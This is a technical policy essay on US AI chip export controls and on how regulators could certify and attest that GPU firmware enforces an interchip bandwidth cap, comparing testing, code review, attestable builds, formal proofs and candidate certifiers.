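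The United States once used the bandwidth between chips as a test for export controls. In October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export chips to China if they met two conditions. The first was a total transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions and all inputs and outputs except those to volatile memory. The second was a computing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions. Its direct links to other chips carried 600 GB/s, and its 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second gave it a score of 4,992. NVIDIA then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing score but whose links carried only 400 GB/s.

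The rule was precise about connections and directions. It also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a cap that new firmware could lift would not have been enough. NVIDIA said nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. The rule therefore concerned what the hardware could do, and exporters complied by changing the product, so the chip did not need to attest anything after the sale.

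In October 2023, the department dropped the bandwidth condition. A score of 4,800 was now enough on its own to control a chip, which brought in the A800. The rule also covered chips with a score of at least 1,600 if their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, was at least 5.92. This made it harder to avoid the rule by combining many smaller chips. Bandwidth became a criterion again in April 2025, when the government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case approval for chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Officials can check a chip's specifications against all these thresholds before it ships.

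The Chip Security Act concerns where chips go after export. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), presented security mechanisms as a way to detect smuggling, which could allow larger shipments to partner countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page.

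The revised text, as quoted by Rehman, defines a chip security mechanism as one based on software, firmware, hardware or physical means, including periodic audits at the customer's site. It lists firmware as one way to detect diversion but does not require anyone to certify how the firmware behaves, and an inspector who counts chips in a data center could satisfy the definition. The Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism within a year of enactment, compared with 180 days in the 2025 version. It would also have up to two years to study enhanced mechanisms and two more to require them, if it chose to.

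The industry disputes whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), estimated that Congress would need to approve $12 million in spending from 2026 to 2031.

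Supporters then tried to attach the act to the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered by Representative Bill Huizenga, would start with an assessment of possible mechanisms on the day of enactment. On December 4, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three chip bills and needed only the Senate Banking Committee chair's approval. The leaders were expected to release the text within days, and neither chamber had held its final vote. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the three bills, said that exported chips "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

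A firmware property could still become useful under the act. The committee's version would require reports to the Commerce Department when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited destinations, including when there is evidence that someone has disabled or spoofed the mechanism. If the department chose a location check that runs in firmware, it would need some assurance that the check still worked. "Approved firmware with the location check switched on" would be a suitable property to certify, but the quoted text does not require it.

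## Checking that firmware enforces the property

Once a regulator has defined the bandwidth cap, a certifier has to find out which firmware builds enforce it. The regulator will later see only verdicts, so it is unlikely to notice a mistake the certifier makes.

### A firmware cap that failed

In 2021, NVIDIA began selling gaming cards with a limiter that slowed Ethereum mining, because miners were buying up cards during a shortage. Mining software restored the cards' full mining speed the following year, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*.

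NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, had earlier ruled out a full unlock, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining*. She may well have believed it, but a certifier cannot accept a vendor's confidence as evidence.

NVIDIA also undermined the limiter by accident. TechPowerUp (2022) reports that the company released drivers without it early on and withdrew them only after they had spread among miners. Miners needed only one such driver, however good the limiter was in the others. A certifier therefore has to know about every build that a chip will accept, including mistakes such as build 5 in the running example, which has no cap.

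A bandwidth cap may be easier to enforce than the limiter, because the chip only has to count data, whereas the limiter had to distinguish mining from games. But miners spent more than a year trying to defeat the limiter, which is probably longer than most security reviews last. A state that wanted to train large models would have more money and skill than the miners did.

### Black-box tests

In a black-box test, the examiner runs a real chip and measures what it does without looking at the firmware. To test the cap, the examiner would load all 18 direct links and the host connection at once, count the data in every millisecond, and repeat this in each mode that a user can select. This would expose a cap that leaves out the host connection or averages traffic over a second.

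Tests can reveal violations, but firmware that passes them may still violate the property in an untested case. A chip with 40 on/off settings would have about 1.1 trillion combinations of settings, and testing each for one second would take about 35,000 years. Firmware could also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as the engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions tests.

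Testing can also miss failures that take a long time to appear. Suppose a build's limiter schedules its checks with a 32-bit count of milliseconds, which returns to zero after 49.7 days. If the build stores the time of the next check in a larger variable, that time can be a number the count never reaches. The limiter then stops running, which leaves the chip without a cap until somebody restarts it. A two-week test would miss this failure because it would end before the count returned to zero.

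An outside examiner may be unable to set up the right test. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an updated study of the H100, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) used a server with eight GPUs. They tested only one because the server's confidential mode did not support more than one at a time, but testing the direct links between GPUs requires at least two.

### Source review

A reviewer with the source code can look for places where the cap might fail, mainly by listing every piece of code that can change the limit or switch off the limiter and checking who can trigger each piece. This check might have revealed the flaw in build 1 that lets a user lift the cap.

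A typical NVIDIA chip has 10 to 40 small control processors, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025). Some manage the interfaces between chips, and one, the GPU System Processor, can access everything in the GPU. A reviewer would have to show that none of these processors can bypass the cap. NVIDIA's separation kernel, a small program that divides a processor's software into isolated partitions, makes this easier because reviewers can examine each partition separately.

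Companies already pay for reviews of this kind. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-center hardware, published its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) in 2023. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process from the reviewer's side. The vendor hands over internal design documents and circuit diagrams, and the reviewer works out which attacks matter. The review then has up to three scopes:

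- Scope 1 looks for flaws that could compromise a single component, often by reading its source code.
- Scope 2 examines how the components interact and which of them trust each other.
- Scope 3 covers physical attacks and can include hands-on tests of the chip.

The vendor fixes what it can, and the reviewer retests. For a later release, the reviewer concentrates on what changed since the approved version, which would reduce the work for a certifier who has to examine build 3 soon after build 2.

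*OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) named AMD as one of the first companies to prototype a published summary of such a review, for its MI300X GPUs. The announcement also said that Intel would demonstrate attestation linked to these summaries. A summary comes close to a property certificate, because an independent reviewer signs a statement about particular firmware. But a S.A.F.E. summary records that a competent review took place and what it found, without giving a pass or fail verdict.

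In January 2026, the Open Compute Project added concrete security requirements called S.O.L.I.D., according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. A regulator could write its requirements for the cap in a similar form and ask the same reviewers to check them. The regulator would need a different publication rule, though, because under S.A.F.E. nothing becomes public unless the vendor requests it.

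Reviewers find many flaws even in careful work. NCC Group, a security firm, found 26 vulnerabilities in Caliptra, an open-source component that chip makers build into their products to measure and attest firmware. Caliptra's developers fixed them before the report came out. This count doesn't show how many flaws the reviewers missed. A bug like the one in the 49.7-day timer is easy to overlook because each line of code looks reasonable by itself.

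### Static analysis and fuzzing

Static analysis software, which examines code without running it, can do part of the reviewer's work. It can trace whether a value supplied by a user could reach the register that holds the limit. It might also flag the timer bug, because the code compares two numbers of different sizes. Static analyzers often raise false alarms, so a person has to check the warnings.

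Fuzzing runs the code on a very large number of automatically generated inputs and watches for failures. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, but exceeding the cap does not crash the firmware, so the certifier would have to add a check that stops the program whenever more than 0.2 GB passes in a millisecond. The fuzzer would also need a simulated clock that it could set close to the 49.7-day mark, or it would miss the timer bug just as a black-box test would.

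Even a long fuzzing run leaves some code untested. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) fuzzed 287 functions with known vulnerabilities for up to ten minutes each. Although the functions had a median length of only 47 lines, the inputs reached on average 84% of the lines and 74% of the branches, the points where a program chooses between two paths. More time did not help. If a user could lift the cap through one of the untested branches, the fuzzer would miss it.

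### Connecting the source to the binary

A measurement identifies the compiled program (the binary), not its source code. A vendor could show the certifier clean source code and ship a binary built from something else. A speaker at FOSDEM (2024), an open-source software conference, pointed out that a vendor can publish the reference value of a malicious binary. A vendor may also ship such a binary unknowingly. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders replaced a source file during the build and left the company's stored source code untouched.

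A reproducible build solves this because the same source code, tools and settings always produce the same binary, bit for bit. The certifier compiles the source independently and compares hashes. For firmware, the comparison would have to leave out the vendor's signature, which the certifier cannot recreate.

Many builds are not reproducible. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) lists common reasons: compilers insert the time of the build, parallel tasks finish in a different order, and tools record the full paths of files. Any one of these can change the final hash. Reproducibility also doesn't protect against a malicious compiler, because everyone who uses it will reproduce the same backdoor.

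Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, avoid the need for a second build. They run the first one in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer and that can attest to the software inside it. The build proceeds as follows:

1. The server starts a new TEE from a public image with a known measurement. The image includes the compiler.
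2. A small supervising program in the TEE opens a sandbox, a restricted area for the build.
3. The sandbox downloads the source code and reports its hash to the supervisor, which accepts only one such hash.
4. The build runs. It may execute any code the project contains, so the supervisor doesn't trust it from this point on.
5. The sandbox reports the hash of the finished binary.
6. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement of the image, the source hash and the binary hash.

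Step 3 has to come before step 4. Otherwise, a malicious build script could alter the source code and then report the hash of the clean version.

Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested it on nine small programs and two large ones. The small ones included five packages that the Debian project had not managed to make reproducible. Starting the TEE took about 42 seconds, which the build times below do not include:

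| Build | Ordinary server | TEE | TEE with hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeoVim, a text editor | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |
| Clang, a large compiler | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| All eleven programs | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 14 min |

The total build time rose by 14% with the standard sandbox and by 62% with the hardened one. NeoVim built faster inside the TEE, probably because everything there stays in memory. These delays would hardly matter for a vendor that releases a few firmware builds a year.

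The certifier now has to trust the TEE's manufacturer and the image. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend building the first image reproducibly but leave that to future work. Arko and Asad build theirs reproducibly in Kettle, an open-source tool that runs on AMD and Intel hardware. Anyone can rebuild Kettle's image from public source code and confirm its measurement. Kettle can also receive source code through an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE, so a vendor could use it for secret firmware.

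States that distrust each other's chip makers could combine the two methods. If three TEEs from different manufacturers run the same reproducible build and produce the same binary, a verifier needs to trust only one of the manufacturers, and doesn't have to say which.

*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes how to replace trusted hardware with a mathematical proof that a compiler turned a given source into a given binary. Imamura considers such proofs impractical for heavy workloads like a full software build, because they require more resources as the amount of computation grows.

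### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every input and every moment, including day 49.7, when a 32-bit millisecond counter overflows. NVIDIA already uses formal methods for some of its firmware. Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025) reports that the company writes its boot code and separation kernel in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs.

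The value of such a proof depends on what it proves. *NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era*, a case study by SPARK tool vendor AdaCore, reports that NVIDIA proves its most critical components are free of runtime errors, such as reading past the end of a list. For its root-of-trust software, NVIDIA also proves that the code meets its specification. Proving the absence of runtime errors would not catch the timer bug, because every operation in that code is valid and the limiter just waits for a time that never comes. The bug would be exposed only by trying to prove that the code enforces the cap, because that proof would fail.

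The cap is awkward to prove because it involves time. Moy (2021), in *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link*, lists timing constraints among the requirements that SPARK's proof tool does not check. The certifier could split the problem in two. Suppose the limiter counts data in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. A period of one millisecond can overlap 11 of these steps, because it may begin and end partway through one. If b is the most data that the firmware allows in a step, the cap holds when:

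11 × b ≤ 0.2 GB

So b can be at most about 0.018 GB. The proof tool can check that the code never allows more than b in one step. Someone must separately establish that each step lasts 0.1 milliseconds, which depends on the chip's clock and on whether other tasks can delay the limiter. A drawback of this design is that it holds steady traffic to about 182 GB/s instead of 200.

### Attestable audit

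With all these methods, the regulator has to take the certifier's word that the examination took place. Imamura's *Attestable Audit*, presented at a workshop in the fall of 2026, replaces the certifier's signature with evidence from hardware. One protected program certifies that source code with a certain hash produced a certain binary, as in an attestable build. Another runs automated audits on the source code and certifies the results along with the source hash. If the source hash is the same in both certificates, a verifier can connect the binary to the audit without seeing any code.

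The design assumes that the developer may cheat by presenting forged or outdated certificates, or by combining certificates that do not belong together. The developer expects the verifier to follow the protocol but to try to learn about the secret code. Both trust the makers of the TEE hardware, but not the operating system or other software outside the TEE. Imamura leaves physical attacks out of the security analysis and takes the quality of the audit tools as given.

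The protocol has seven steps:

1. The developer builds the firmware in the protected builder and audits the same source code in the protected auditor, and receives a certificate from each.
2. The developer installs the binary on the device.
3. The developer sends both certificates to the verifier.
4. The device proves its current measurement to the verifier through ordinary attestation.
5. The verifier works out from the builder's public release what the builder's own measurement should be, and checks the build certificate against it.
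6. The verifier checks the audit certificate in the same way.
7. The verifier confirms that both certificates contain the same source hash and the same hash of the build settings, and that the binary in the build certificate is the one on the device.

Suppose the vendor in the running example audits the source code of build 4, which has the cap, and installs build 5, which doesn't. The device then reports the measurement of build 5. The build certificate for build 4 doesn't match that measurement, and the one for build 5 contains a different source hash from the audit certificate. The verifier therefore rejects the chip at step 7 whichever build certificate it receives.

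The audit can be any automated check, including fuzzing, static analysis, review by an AI model, or checking a formal proof that the developer supplies privately. The certificate lists the tools that ran and their settings. For the cap, a proof would be much stronger evidence than a fuzzing result, which shows only that one run found no failure.

The prototype is much simpler than the design. It checks a Python script's syntax and scans the script with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes. Both steps run inside Intel SGX, a TEE for individual programs. The hardware then signs a report that covers the scan results and the script's hash. The prototype only produces audit certificates; it has no builder and doesn't carry out the verifier's checks. Nobody has tried the method on GPU firmware.

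Imamura acknowledges that a developer can run many audits and disclose only the favorable ones, and recommends that the relying party specify which audits it requires. A regulator could list the tools, settings and running time in the property profile for the cap. But fuzzing is random, so a developer could still repeat the prescribed run until one attempt found nothing. To prevent this, the regulator could choose the random starting value after the developer has fixed the source hash.

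The compiler and audit tools must also be trustworthy, so the builder and auditor must be open to public inspection. This could be a problem for GPU vendors. NVIDIA, for example, has added its own extensions to the RISC-V processor design, so its firmware may need a modified compiler, which NVIDIA would have to make public.

Physical attacks are another weakness. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the signing keys of current TEEs with equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with those keys could forge both certificates. Imamura therefore wants a neutral party to host the builder and auditor, and suggests cloud providers. But in AI governance, a large cloud provider may be the operator under inspection, in which case it would not be neutral.

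The scheme hides the source code but not the version, because the verifier sees the device's measurement and could still use it to sort the fleet by build. To hide versions from the regulator, a translator would have to act as the verifier and pass on only the verdict. The hash of the build settings may also reveal the settings themselves. If the only setting were a bandwidth limit, anyone could hash each whole number from 1 to 1,000 and see which one matched.

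### Closed firmware and AI tools

If the vendor won't share its source code, the examiner has to work from the binary. Specialists have long done this by hand, using decompilers that turn a binary back into rough, hard-to-read code. NVIDIA's offensive security team found 18 vulnerabilities this way in another company's server-management firmware.

AI has reduced the human labor needed to analyze firmware. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model could analyze closed-source software. According to the security vendor Penligent, the model reconstructs plausible source code from a binary, then searches both together for flaws. The security firm Bishop Fox found that an AI agent could independently repeat a firmware analysis that one of the firm's senior researchers had done by hand.

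The reconstructed code is useful for finding flaws but is poor evidence that none exist. Liu and colleagues tested eight AI decompilation systems by running the original and reconstructed functions on the same inputs. Among reconstructions that passed all the tests in standard benchmarks, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on other inputs, and for one system 13% did. In a test on real-world code, the strongest model for cleaning up a conventional decompiler's output raised the share of functions that compiled from 75% to 90% but lowered the share that behaved like the original from 74% to 62%.

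The most worrying result for a certifier is that in up to a tenth of cases, the crash that revealed a known vulnerability no longer occurred in the reconstructed code. An examiner who read only a reconstruction of build 1 might therefore find a working cap and certify the build, although the binary still had the flaw.

GPU firmware is probably harder for AI to analyze than most software. In *SoK*, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested AI source recovery on 45,000 samples and found it did worse on compact instruction sets for embedded processors, on heavily optimized code, and especially on languages other than C. NVIDIA writes its most critical firmware in SPARK, which is based on Ada. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) likewise expects AI models to do best on widely used software and less well on specialized firmware. It adds that nobody outside Anthropic knew how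 many false alarms Mythos produced before people filtered its results.

AI may help more with proofs, because a model can write a long proof and a separate program can check every step, so the certifier does not have to trust the model. This could make it practical for vendors to prove the cap itself, not only the absence of runtime errors. People would still have to decide whether the proved statement matches the regulator's definition and whether its assumptions about the hardware are true.

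### What firmware review cannot see

Those assumptions can fail even when the firmware is correct. Moy describes an exercise in which two security researchers, Zabrocki and Matrosov, attacked NVIDIA firmware written in SPARK. They found a vulnerability in the specification of the RISC-V processor the firmware ran on, and exploited it by physically disturbing the chip. The proof about the firmware was still valid, but it depended on the processor behaving as intended.

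The firmware might correctly cap the traffic that its counter reports, but the counter might miss one of the connections. An operator with physical access might also make the processor skip the instruction that enforces the cap. Kondziela and colleagues recently attacked a device's main chip this way to get past its firmware checks at startup, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible.

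To look for these problems, the certifier needs the chip's design files as well as its firmware. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) recommends reviewing the hardware description code for the most sensitive parts of a chip, along with physical tests. Even then, the certifier has examined only the design and a few samples, and must assume the factory made the other chips the same way.

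A vendor could reduce the amount of firmware the certifier must check by building the cap into the hardware. If the vendor in the example permanently disabled 17 of the 18 direct links with fuses, the last link and the host connection could together carry at most 178 GB/s, whatever firmware the chip ran. The certifier would then have to check the fuses and the remaining connections, but not the limiter in every firmware build. But the chip could use only 50 GB/s of its 200 GB/s allowance on direct links, while a firmware cap would let it use the full allowance there.

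## Choosing who certifies the mapping and who applies it

The certifier decides that build 3 enforces the bandwidth cap and signs a certificate for that build. The translator checks whether a particular chip runs build 3 and, if it does, signs a verdict that the cap is in force.

Certifying the mapping and applying it require different information. The certifier needs the source code and design documents but doesn't need to know which chips run which build. The translator, who applies the mapping, needs each chip's exact measurements but can work without the source code. NVIDIA currently does the closest equivalent of both jobs for its own chips.

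### What each can get wrong

| Mistake | In the running example | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| The certifier approves a build that lacks the property | 100 chips on build 1 pass although a user can lift the cap | the regulator, and everyone who obeys the rule |
| The certifier refuses or delays a sound build | the operator cannot install build 4 without failing attestation | the operator and the vendor |
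| The translator passes a chip that no certificate covers | a chip on build 5 passes | the regulator |
| The translator rejects a valid certificate | 400 chips on build 3 fail | the operator |
| The translator leaks measurements | a rival learns which 100 chips run build 1 | the operator and the host state |

A false certificate affects every chip that runs the build, while a faulty translator affects one chip if it is inside that chip and all 1,000 if it is a central service handling the fleet.

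Giving the jobs to separate parties means that no one party holds both the source code and the fleet's patch records. It also makes the certifier's mistakes easier to trace, because each certificate is a signed statement about a specific build. But either party can still cause a false verdict alone, the certifier by signing a false certificate and the translator by ignoring the certificates. A wrong verdict from the translator leaves less evidence than a false certificate, because the regulator never sees the measurements behind the verdict. In the IBM proxy design of 2004, only the proxy can check that the chip's report is recent, because Poritz and colleagues allow it to send the machine a different nonce from the one it received.

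The regulator also loses a way to check the reference values. *PAL*M* (2026), which applies property attestation to large generative models, points out that a verifier can recompute them in ordinary attestation but must get them from a trusted party in property attestation.

The regulator can at least choose whom to trust for each statement. Poritz and colleagues call this choice a trust policy. Their verifier might trust a software distributor to say which files belong to which product, but not how secure the product is. For AI chips, the vendor could sign a statement that a certain hash belongs to build 3, and somebody else could sign one that build 3 enforces the cap.

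A narrow trust policy can reveal what the scheme is meant to hide. If a regulator accepts certificates from only one vendor, every chip that passes must be running that vendor's firmware. Poritz and colleagues suggest that a machine could withhold its attestation under such a policy.

### Candidates for the certifier

| Certifier | Access to source | Incentives | Speed at each release | Liability | Acceptance abroad |
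|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | complete | wants its chips to pass | same day | for false statements to customers or the state | weak among rivals |
| Accredited laboratory | by contract | the vendor pays it | weeks to more than a year | usually limited by contract | good among allies |
| National agency | if the vendor agrees or the law requires it | serves its own state | depends on its staff | often hard to sue | weak among rivals |
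| Joint body of rival states | needs every member's consent | members may stall | probably slow | set by treaty | strong among members |
| Several signers with a quorum | each signer needs it | biases partly cancel out | as fast as the last signature needed | divided | strong if each side has signers |

A vendor could sign a property certificate on the day it releases a build, as NVIDIA generates its reference manifests with each new driver. But the vendor would be judging its own product. NVIDIA has accidentally released drivers without its mining limiter, and a system that automatically certified every release would have certified those drivers too.

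Rival governments may not believe the vendor. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any, and a certificate from the same company would have done little to resolve the dispute. Poritz and colleagues also let owners certify the code on their own machines. That can work inside a company, but in AI governance the owner is often the party being inspected.

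### Accredited laboratories

The Common Criteria are the longest-running model for independent certification. A licensed laboratory examines the product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's report and signs the certificate. The vendor usually pays. Poritz and colleagues gave an early example of a property based on such a certificate, in which a machine could prove that it ran a version of SUSE Linux evaluated at EAL2+ against a particular protection profile.

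The evaluation levels, EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examines the product, not how secure the product is. Evaluators do not have to see source code at levels below EAL4. A certificate for the bandwidth cap would therefore need at least EAL4, or a protection profile that requires a review of the limiter's code.

More than 30 countries, including the United States, Germany, Japan and India, have an arrangement to recognize each other's certificates. Since 2014, it has covered only evaluations up to EAL2 and those that follow a protection profile developed jointly by member countries. The most widely accepted certificates may therefore involve no source review. A joint profile for AI chips could require source review, but the members would have to agree on the profile. China and Russia do not belong to the arrangement, so they would have no duty to accept the resulting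 certificates.

Evaluations commonly take several months to more than a year and often cost the vendor hundreds of thousands of dollars in total. This is a poor fit for firmware that changes every three months, the interval Petrie and colleagues suggested for flexHEG. If a vendor submitted a build in January and the evaluation took nine months, the vendor would have released three newer builds by the time the certificate arrived in October. The Common Criteria have a shorter procedure for minor changes, in which the vendor describes what changed and the certification body decides whether it affects security. A change to the limiter would probably not qualify.

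The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. program is closer to what a firmware certifier would do. The project approves the reviewers, and a vendor hires one of them. The reviewer signs a short report that includes the firmware's hash, so a verifier can match the report to a chip's measurement. Price and duration depend on the contract and on how many of the three scopes the review covers. A review of a small update probably takes weeks.

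S.A.F.E. has no national body that checks the reviewer's work, and it grew out of the needs of large data-center companies that buy hardware. Some of those companies would be operators under an AI rule, so a regulator could not simply adopt their list of approved reviewers. The regulator could instead combine the two models by having an approved laboratory review each build, as in S.A.F.E., and a public body check the findings against the property profile and sign the certificate.

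Under either model, a laboratory that fails too many builds may lose customers to a more lenient one. The regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning laboratories to vendors and paying the laboratories from a common fee.

### Government agencies and joint bodies

A national agency does not depend on the vendor for income, and it may have legal power to demand source code. Chen and colleagues add that a government certifier could check whether a configuration complies with the law. Their example was privacy law, but the same check would work for a limit on AI chips.

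Britain tried something similar with telecoms equipment. From 2010, Huawei paid for a center in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined its products with full access to the source code. An oversight board led by the British government reported on the work each year. In 2018, the board said it could give only limited assurance that the risks were under control, partly because, without reproducible builds, the center could not confirm that the code it had examined matched the software in use.

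A foreign vendor has reason to fear such access, because an agency that finds a flaw may use it for spying instead of reporting it. Other states may suspect the same of an agency that certifies its own country's chips.

Rival states could certify the mapping through a joint body. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secretive nuclear programs, set up a shared agency in 1991 in which each country's inspectors check the other's facilities. Those inspectors mainly account for nuclear material, but certifying a chip would require showing a rival's engineers how it works. The flexHEG proposal avoids this by making the design open source, which current AI chip vendors would be unlikely to do.

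Two states could also do without a permanent certifier. *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Chen, Löhr and colleagues, 2008) describes a protocol in which the two parties agree in advance on a set of configurations they both trust. The device then proves that its configuration is in the set without revealing which one it is. Each party still has to examine every build, either itself or through experts it chooses, and both see the full list of acceptable hashes, but neither has to accept the other's certifier.

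Rival states could also automate part of the work with Imamura's attestable auditor, which each of them could inspect beforehand. They would still have to agree on the tools and on which results are good enough.

### Requiring several signatures

States could each appoint a certifier and require a minimum number of signatures, instead of sharing one body. If a certificate needs k of n signatures, a false certificate requires k dishonest or mistaken signers, and n − k + 1 signers can block a sound build by refusing to sign. With five signers and a quorum of three, both numbers are three. With a quorum of four, two signers can block a build.

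Suppose that each signer has a 20% chance of missing a certain flaw and a 90% chance of approving a sound build on time. If they act independently, the results are:

| Signatures required | Flawed build gets a certificate | Sound build gets one on time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59.0% |

Requiring three of five signatures does better on both counts than relying on a single signer, while requiring all five would often delay good firmware. But real reviewers are not independent. If all five use the same fuzzer and hardware documentation, they may all miss the 49.7-day timer bug, and the extra signatures would add little assurance.

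Political blocs also affect the choice of quorum. If two rivals each appoint two signers and a neutral state appoints the fifth, a quorum of three lets either rival approve a build with the neutral signer's help. A quorum of four requires at least one signature from each rival, so either can veto a build. The rivals would then need a rule for refusals, such as a duty to demonstrate the alleged flaw within 30 days.

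Each signer could issue an ordinary signature, and the translator would count them. The signers could instead use a threshold signature, in which each holds a share of one key and any k of them can together produce one signature. Separate signatures show who approved the build, which helps if the build turns out to be flawed. A threshold signature can hide who approved it, so a signer that fears pressure at home may prefer this option.

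### Liability for missed flaws

Chen and colleagues observed in 2006 that certifiers are usually liable only for intentional misbehavior, not for weaknesses they fail to detect, and compared this with safety tests and the Common Criteria. Under that practice, if the certifier of build 1 had missed the flaw in good faith, it would not be liable, even though the cap did not work on 100 chips.

Courts have sometimes gone further. In 2021, a Paris appeals court held the German certifier TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence. It had certified the quality system of a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland said that it, too, was a victim of the fraud. Victims had waited years for the ruling, and a rule on AI chips would need faster enforcement.

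If certifiers were fully liable for every flaw they missed, few laboratories would accept the work, and those that did would charge heavily. A regulator could use smaller penalties. For example, it could require the certifier to pay a fixed reward to anyone who demonstrates a way around the cap in a certified build, and withdraw the certifier's approval if this happened repeatedly. The certifier would then have a reason to look harder for flaws without facing unlimited claims.

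### A translator inside the chip

Whoever runs the translator can usually see the exact measurements, so where the translator runs largely determines who learns them. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for an online translator, but all the options here rely on one.

A translator inside the chip keeps the measurements from leaving it. But it adds complexity to the part of the chip that must be most secure, and the vendor would have to supply it through new hardware or firmware.

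The regulator still has to know that the translator is genuine, which requires an exact measurement of it. If the translator were part of the main firmware, that measurement would reveal the firmware build, which property-based attestation is meant to hide. The translator therefore has to be a component that the chip measures separately and the vendor rarely changes.

The bootloader, the small program that starts the main firmware, is a natural place to apply the mapping. Kühn, Selhorst and Stüble proposed such a design for ordinary computers in *Realizing property-based attestation and sealing with commonly available hard- and software* (2007). According to Chen, Löhr and colleagues, the design changes startup so that the TPM stores abstract values representing properties, rather than storing file hashes. Such a value could be a public key associated with a property certificate.

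On an AI chip, this could work as follows:

1. The hardware measures the bootloader exactly and records its hash.
2. The bootloader hashes the main firmware but does not record this hash.
3. It looks for a valid certificate that covers the hash.
4. If it finds one, it extends a register with the value for "bandwidth cap". Otherwise, it extends the register with a value that means "no property".
5. The chip later signs an ordinary report with the bootloader's hash and the property value.

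Builds 1 to 4 would all produce the same report, and only the bootloader would handle the hash of the main firmware. The regulator would need a reference value for the bootloader and one for the property. The design still requires a certifier. It also has a weakness, because if the certifier withdrew the certificate for build 1, the register would keep the old value until the chip restarted.

### Firmware that records its own properties

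In the 2022 accelerator design, the firmware checks its own state. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* gives an example in which startup code tests whether the debug port is off. The code extends register 23 with one fixed value if the port is off and another if it is on. The same method could record whether a bandwidth limiter is set to 200 GB/s.

This changes what the certifier has to check. Nobody has to certify each combination of settings, because the code tests the setting directly. But someone must still confirm that the code performs the test correctly and that nothing can change the setting afterwards. Without the first check, a build that always recorded the favorable value would pass.

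The design uses one register for a chain of properties, so each combination of answers gives a different final value. The hardware vendor supplies a list of acceptable values. Two yes-or-no properties give four possible values, and the seven in the sample accelerator description would give 128. A verifier that asked about only one property could also use the full list to tell which others the chip has. A separate register for each property would avoid this.

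The sample report, which goes to the remote verifier, includes the firmware version, a device identifier and the contents of other registers. That suits the cloud customers the design is meant for, but an AI regulator would receive the details that the operator wanted to withhold. The researchers, from Huawei and ETH Zurich, tested their accelerator in simulation, with a separate security chip for attestation.

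### A verification proxy

IBM's verification proxy places the translator between the device and the verifier. Applied to an AI chip, the exchange would be:

1. The regulator sends the proxy a nonce, the public key that identifies the chip, and its trust policy.
2. The proxy asks the chip's host computer for a report. The host can refuse if it does not trust this proxy.
3. The chip signs its measurements, and the host returns them through an encrypted channel with the log of loaded components.
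4. The proxy works out the configuration and looks for property certificates from certifiers that the trust policy accepts.
5. The proxy signs a verdict that contains the regulator's request and the properties it could confirm.

The operator has to trust the proxy to keep the measurements secret, and the regulator has to trust it to report the properties correctly. Both can verify the proxy's software through ordinary attestation. Exact hashes cause little trouble here because Poritz and colleagues expect only a few approved proxy configurations.

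The proxy can run on a dedicated machine, on a company's firewall, or in an isolated compartment on the computer under inspection. On a firewall, it hides the details of employees' computers from outsiders. The isolated compartment has its own virtual TPM, so the verifier can check the proxy's code without seeing the rest of the machine.

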